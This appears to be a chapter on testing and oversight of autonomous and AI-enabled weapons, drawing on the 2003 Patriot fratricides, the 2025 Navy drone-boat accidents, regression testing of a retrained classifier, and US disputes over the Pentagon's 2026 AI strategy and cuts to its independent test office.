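On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. Its criteria for these missiles were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification transponder wasn't working. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they had a poorer picture of the airspace because part of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

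Within days, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and hit it. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command found that the system had misidentified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

In January 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance. It found that the identification system performed poorly and that the air defence units shared too little information. It also found that the Patriot worked largely automatically, with crews trained to trust its software. This way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board recommended giving operators more control.

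Three incidents in 41,000 sorties is about 1 in 14,000. Many sorties never came near a Patriot, so the rate per encounter was higher, but a test with 200 friendly passes could still easily have missed the problem. The concept review had a better chance of catching it, because reviewers could have asked which anti-radiation missiles Iraq had and narrowed the description to match. An operational test with many friendly aircraft, some with broken transponders, could have exposed how much the crews relied on the computer.

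More testing alone might not have been enough. The board noted that the identification problem had already appeared in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. An assurance case that listed the transponder as a weak point would at least have required an official to sign it.

The Patriot's rules for classifying targets were hand-written, so none of this depended on machine learning. A learned classifier could make the same mistake, and reviewers would have no written rules to narrow.

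### The drone-boat mishaps of 2025

In August 2025, Reuters reporter Jeans described two accidents that happened during tests of US Navy drone boats. In July, a boat stalled off California during a demonstration of the Pentagon's leading autonomous vessels. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second boat hit the stalled boat's side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes footage of the second boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave.

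A few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical treatment.

A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents came from software failures combined with human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from another supplier. The Navy and the two boatbuilders declined to comment, so this explanation comes from only one anonymous source. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the software.

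Tests are meant to find faults, and a collision between two empty boats does fairly little harm. The towing accident is more serious because it put a person in danger. A system safety review should have caught the hazard. Engineers using STPA would consider what happens if the engine receives a command to accelerate while the boat is under tow, and would probably add a switch that physically disconnects the throttle.

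Integration tests offered the best chance of catching the problem before the collision, because Saronic and BlackSea could each have tested its own boat thoroughly and still missed a fault in how the systems worked together. Testers could have connected both suppliers' software on a hardware bench, simulated a stalled boat ahead and delayed some messages. A runtime monitor that stopped a boat before it reached an obstacle might also have prevented the collision.

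### Testing a new version

A regression test repeats old tests on new software to check that nothing has got worse. It should compare the two versions scenario by scenario, because the totals can mislead.

Suppose engineers retrain the camera network on winter pictures and call the result version 13. Testers repeat the 10,000 simulated passes by light aircraft from the legal review:

| Setting | Passes | Version 12, wrong decisions to intercept | Version 13, wrong decisions to intercept |
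|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, seen from the side | 6,000 | 0 | 9 |
| Daylight, head-on | 2,500 | 5 | 2 |
| Dusk and dawn | 1,500 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 20 | 16 |

Version 13 makes fewer mistakes than version 12, but nine of them are new, and all nine happen in daylight, when the aircraft may attack without approval. The flying club sends eight aircraft a day past the runway side-on in daylight and one head-on. Before the width and transponder checks are applied, version 12 would wrongly select one of these aircraft for attack about every 500 days. Version 13 would do so about every 78 days, which makes it about six times worse for this airfield under these restrictions, despite its better overall score.

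Which reviews a change reopens depends on what it affects:

| Change | What has to happen again |
|---|---|
| New wording on the operator's screen | Software tests and a short trial with operators |
| New onboard processor | Hardware tests, timing checks and any proofs that depend on the processor |
| Retrained camera network | Simulated passes, some flights, the safety assessment and a legal check of the results |
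| Permission to attack by itself at night | Concept, legal and safety reviews, then operational tests at night |
| Move to another airfield | Legal conditions, local traffic and the simulator's terrain, even with identical software |
| Search for trucks 40 kilometres away | Every review, plus both senior approvals |

The table covers changes that someone decides to make. The enemy can also change its drones while the software stays the same, and the manual requires plans to list the measurements that testers will have to repeat when threats change.

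Wood and Hamilton warn that testing can take longer than building the next version. Suppose engineers retrain once a week, and each version needs 1 day of simulation, 3.5 days of hardware tests, 5 days of flights, and 3 days of analysis and legal checks, for a total of 12.5 days. If one team tests every version in order, finishing each before starting the next, the tenth version will be 62 days old when the team approves it. If the team always takes the newest version and skips the others, it will never approve one more than about 20 days old.

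The testers could also overlap the work, simulating version 14 while flying version 13. The slowest stage takes five days, so they could then keep up with weekly versions. Much of the delay therefore comes from how the work is organised.

The remaining difficulty is that if a new version arrives every week, none builds up much experience in the field. The aircraft meets about 1,400 harmless objects in a week. Even if it attacks none of them, that record supports only a claim that it wrongly attacks fewer than about 1 in 470. A service should retrain the system when monitoring gives it a reason to, since a new version brings new risks as well as improvements.

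### Advisers inside defence firms

Wood and Hamilton accept that some rules slow fielding unnecessarily, but warn that many seemingly pointless ones exist because of past accidents, some of them deadly. They also think cutting rules can't remove the basic difficulty of testing machine learning quickly. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms in the United States and other NATO countries. The advisers would be available on request and would have no power to approve or block anything. Wood and Hamilton think this would speed up legal review, senior review and testing without adding oversight.

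Pump Court Chambers' *The lawyer belongs at the design table, not the final gate* makes a similar argument for legal advice. Its author spent 20 years watching weapons reach military units, some with problems that nobody had raised while the design was still easy to change. The author now works on this for a living, which is a reason for some caution, but is right that changes are easier to make early. For the airfield aircraft, an adviser could have suggested the wingspan check in the first month, when it would have taken a few lines of code.

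Advisers may lose their independence. After two years with a firm, an adviser has colleagues there and may hope for a job. An adviser who later reviews the weapon will also be judging their own advice. Even an honest adviser can spoil a test. Someone who knows that the testers' secret data include helicopters at dusk will naturally suggest collecting more such pictures. The network will then do well on the secret data, but nobody will know how it performs in situations the adviser didn't think of.

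The proposal would be safer with a few rules. The government should pay the advisers and rotate them every year or two. They shouldn't see the secret test data or review a weapon they advised on. The firm should keep a record of their advice, so that reviewers can see which advice it chose to ignore. A written record adds some of the overhead that Wood and Hamilton want to avoid, but without it the reviewers would have to rediscover everything the advisers had found.

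### The case for speed

In its AI strategy, issued on 9 January, the Department of War (2026) argues that competition makes delay the greater risk. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Hegseth's statement in the memo that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins". He tells commanders to measure how long each update takes and the rate of adoption, and to treat both as decisive.

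Hegseth also said that barriers in testing now count as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A new team can waive requirements that aren't in a statute and refer other obstacles to the Deputy Secretary. Manual 5000.101 is a department document, so the team could presumably waive parts of it. The independent test office is harder to bypass because Congress created it by statute.

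The strategy has a good argument behind it, because some faults appear only in use, and a service that fields a restricted version early can learn from that use while a slower one is still planning its tests. The airfield aircraft's monitoring after the first snow is an example. But update time and adoption measure only how quickly new software arrives and how many people use it. A unit could do very well on both with version 13, so commanders would also need to measure wrong attacks and near misses.

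Critics of the strategy also object to its omissions. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) describes a six-page document built around seven "pace-setting projects". In a speech on 12 January, Hegseth defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses securely and lawfully, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). Testers following Manual 5000.101 assess five older principles, and one of them, "governable", includes the ability to disengage a system that misbehaves. The call-off button provides this ability for the airfield aircraft, which needs it however responsible AI is defined.

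In September, Democratic lawmakers wrote that the department had put adoption ahead of governance and that this may have led to faulty operations, according to Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*.

### The case for independent testing

The people who build a weapon want it to pass its tests, and so does the service that has promised it to its commanders. Congress therefore created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after the Senate voted 91 to 5 in favour. In a letter of 12 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote that Congress acted because M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun was failing tests (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The Pentagon cancelled the gun in 1985 after spending about $1.8 billion.

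On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justified the cuts by citing an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". Hegseth expected them to save $300 million a year. The lawmakers say the department has never given Congress the analysis behind the decision.

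*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes than before, some in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. Their colleagues had just lost their jobs, which may have influenced these views. The audit also had more concrete findings. Ending a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the staff lost some of their secure workspace.

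| | Before the cuts | After the cuts | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts, by GAO's breakdown | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025) | 45 (January 2026) |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |
| Budget | $348.7 million (fiscal 2025) | $336.1 million (fiscal 2026) | $112.4 million (requested for fiscal 2027) |

Sources differ on how many staff the office had before the cuts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, while the breakdown in GAO's appendix adds up to 89. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 staff in all. All three give 30 civilian posts after the cuts. By GAO's count, the office has since regained 15 posts, including six for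 space and strategic warfare and four for cyber assessments. Land warfare, which would probably cover an Army interceptor, regained only one and now has five posts, down from 19.

Programmes left the oversight list for several reasons, including cancellations and mergers, so the shorter list doesn't mean that 92 active weapons lost their independent check. The gap in oversight of fast-track programmes is bigger. The office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them, yet by February 2026 its list included only 15 of roughly 110, according to Scanlon's (2026) *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staff told GAO that the services might use the fast route to avoid some tests. A small autonomous interceptor is the kind of weapon a service would buy through that route.

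Outsiders can also see less, because the office removed its public annual reports from its website in the summer of 2026, as Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. The department said it did this to strengthen operational security, according to POGO, a watchdog group that has republished the reports. The reports had always been unclassified, and in mid-August anyone who knew the address could still find some of them on the department's site.

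The latest budget request, the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026), would cut the independent office's account by two-thirds, though some of that work may have moved elsewhere. It would not cut testing as a whole. It requests $3.8 billion to develop test technology, up from $1.7 billion, and $1.2 billion for test facilities and equipment, up from $0.8 billion. It also requests $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about 486 times what the office would get.

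Congress hadn't passed the defence appropriation when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the request, so the final figure may differ. Section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. As of June, the office was still analysing its workload, and without that analysis Congress has little basis for judging whether $112.4 million is enough.
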